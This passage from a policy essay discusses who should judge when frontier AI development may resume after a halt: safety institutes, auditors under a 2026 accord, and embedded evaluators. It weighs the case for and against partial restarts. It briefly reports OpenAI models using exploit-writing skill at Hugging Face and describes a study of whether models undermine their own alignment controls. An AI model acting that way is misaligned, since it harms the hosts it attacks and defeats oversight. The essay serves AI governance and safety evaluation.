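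If the halt had been over cyber capability, training and internal use would have been harder to approve, because a model that is good at writing exploits can use that skill itself, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face.

### Who checks

Government institutes are the obvious candidates to assess these applications. The Existential Risk Observatory has proposed a treaty under which AI safety institutes would decide when the risk has become unacceptable and a pause should begin, and the same institutes could also judge restarts. They don't depend on the developer for income, and they can compare models from different companies.

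These institutes have relied on developers' cooperation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes its agreements with them as voluntary. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump ordered a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for giving the government access to models up to 30 days before release. In September, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish the framework so that Congress could use it in writing its own rules. Developers applying to resume would also need published criteria so that they could prepare for the tests.

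**Auditors** are due to start work under the White House accord of September 2026, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have joined. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checking:

- controls on capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
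- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord creates no legal duties. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January, but have set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Some auditors may therefore be in place a month before the standards they are supposed to check.

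Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's controls and then assess them, or accept a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits, so she has an interest in stricter standards, but she is right that the accord leaves these points undefined.

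An auditor under the accord checks whether a company's controls work, but it could truthfully report that a filter ran exactly as described without trying to recover the hazardous capability. The resumption condition would have to require that attempt separately and make sure the auditor had people able to carry it out.

**Embedded assessors** can see more of the evidence because they work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, whose biology expertise is better suited to the worked example.

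In its first results from this access, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models was low as of 15 July. However, METR thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then. If crossing a threshold starts or ends a halt, a disagreement like this could decide the outcome, even when both sides think the immediate danger is small.

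Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose the existence of the redactions.

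OpenAI began its own programme in November with four organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says they can publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Delaying publication makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but it shouldn't stop an assessor from immediately telling the body that decides on a restart.

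Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme falls short of the promise.

The assignments also don't include finding out whether someone could restore a removed biological or cyber capability, which a resumption decision requires. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

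Apollo Research got the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, and every resumption assessment should include that right. The assessor can publish the budget, the result for each permission, and a statement of what it could not test or disclose. Nobody should publish the details of a successful attack on a biology filter, but the government institute should see them, along with everything else.

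Having the same team assess every developer would also help. Alaga and Schuett particularly like the idea of a mutual auditor, which would test several companies' models and decide when each could resume. The tests would be more consistent, and no company could shop around for a lenient auditor. Developers may be reluctant to give one organisation that much power, since a long pause could cost them billions of dollars in revenue. As a possible compromise, a shared auditor could run the attacks and a public body could make the decision, with a right of appeal.

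### Arguments for and against partial restarts

A partial restart rewards developers for safety work that they can separate from the rest of the model, such as filtering. Developers who expect this credit have a reason to build the filter before their next training run, when filtering is cheapest. Under a total halt, the same work would earn them no credit. A partial restart also lets the public keep using models for harmless purposes and lets safety researchers keep experimenting on advanced models. Belrose considered this research access important in the 2023 debate.

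A less burdensome halt may also be easier to maintain. Belrose predicted that as countries outside a pause caught up, political pressure would build to lift it as soon as possible, making a gradual restart difficult. Computing hardware would have improved during the pause, so developers could suddenly train much more powerful models. Separate permissions let a government relax the parts of a halt it can justify relaxing and keep the rest.

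PauseAI proposes solving the hardware problem by also pausing relevant hardware improvements, and keeping the halt in place until developers know how to build safe AI. This would prevent a sudden jump if governments could enforce it. But it would take far more international cooperation than a condition on one model, and PauseAI expects enforcement to be harder for software improvements than for hardware.

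Critics of partial restarts also have a good argument about incentives. Alaga and Schuett cite Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A developer that is losing money every day will concentrate on whatever the assessor measures, and it will learn something from each rejection about what the next test is likely to include.

Private questions and fine-tuning attacks are much harder to game than a public benchmark in a single application, but repeated applications weaken this protection. Suppose an inadequate model has a 10% chance of passing because of luck in the choice of tasks and attacks. If the developer applies five times and the chances are independent, the model has a 41% chance of passing at least once. The assessor should limit the number of applications, use new tasks each time, and count earlier failures as evidence.

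A more serious objection is that a partial restart lets general capability keep growing, which makes the removed capability easier to restore. If the developer in the worked example trained a series of increasingly capable reasoning models with the same filter, each could pass the direct test and still be easier to misuse than the one before.

A fixed comparison model and regular retesting are meant to catch successor models that recover more of the removed capability for the same budget. Because the limit is fixed, such a model will fail. Critics can object that every strong general model would eventually fail the document test, which would turn the condition into a cap on general capability. Developers would then press the government to relax the limit just when attackers could most easily restore the removed capabilities.

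Supporters could accept that outcome for open weights and still allow hosted release behind a classifier. This is a defensible way to handle misuse by customers, but it doesn't address PauseAI's concern about the general model itself. A government that shares this concern needs a separate limit on general capability, with its own tests, that developers can't meet by filtering out biology.
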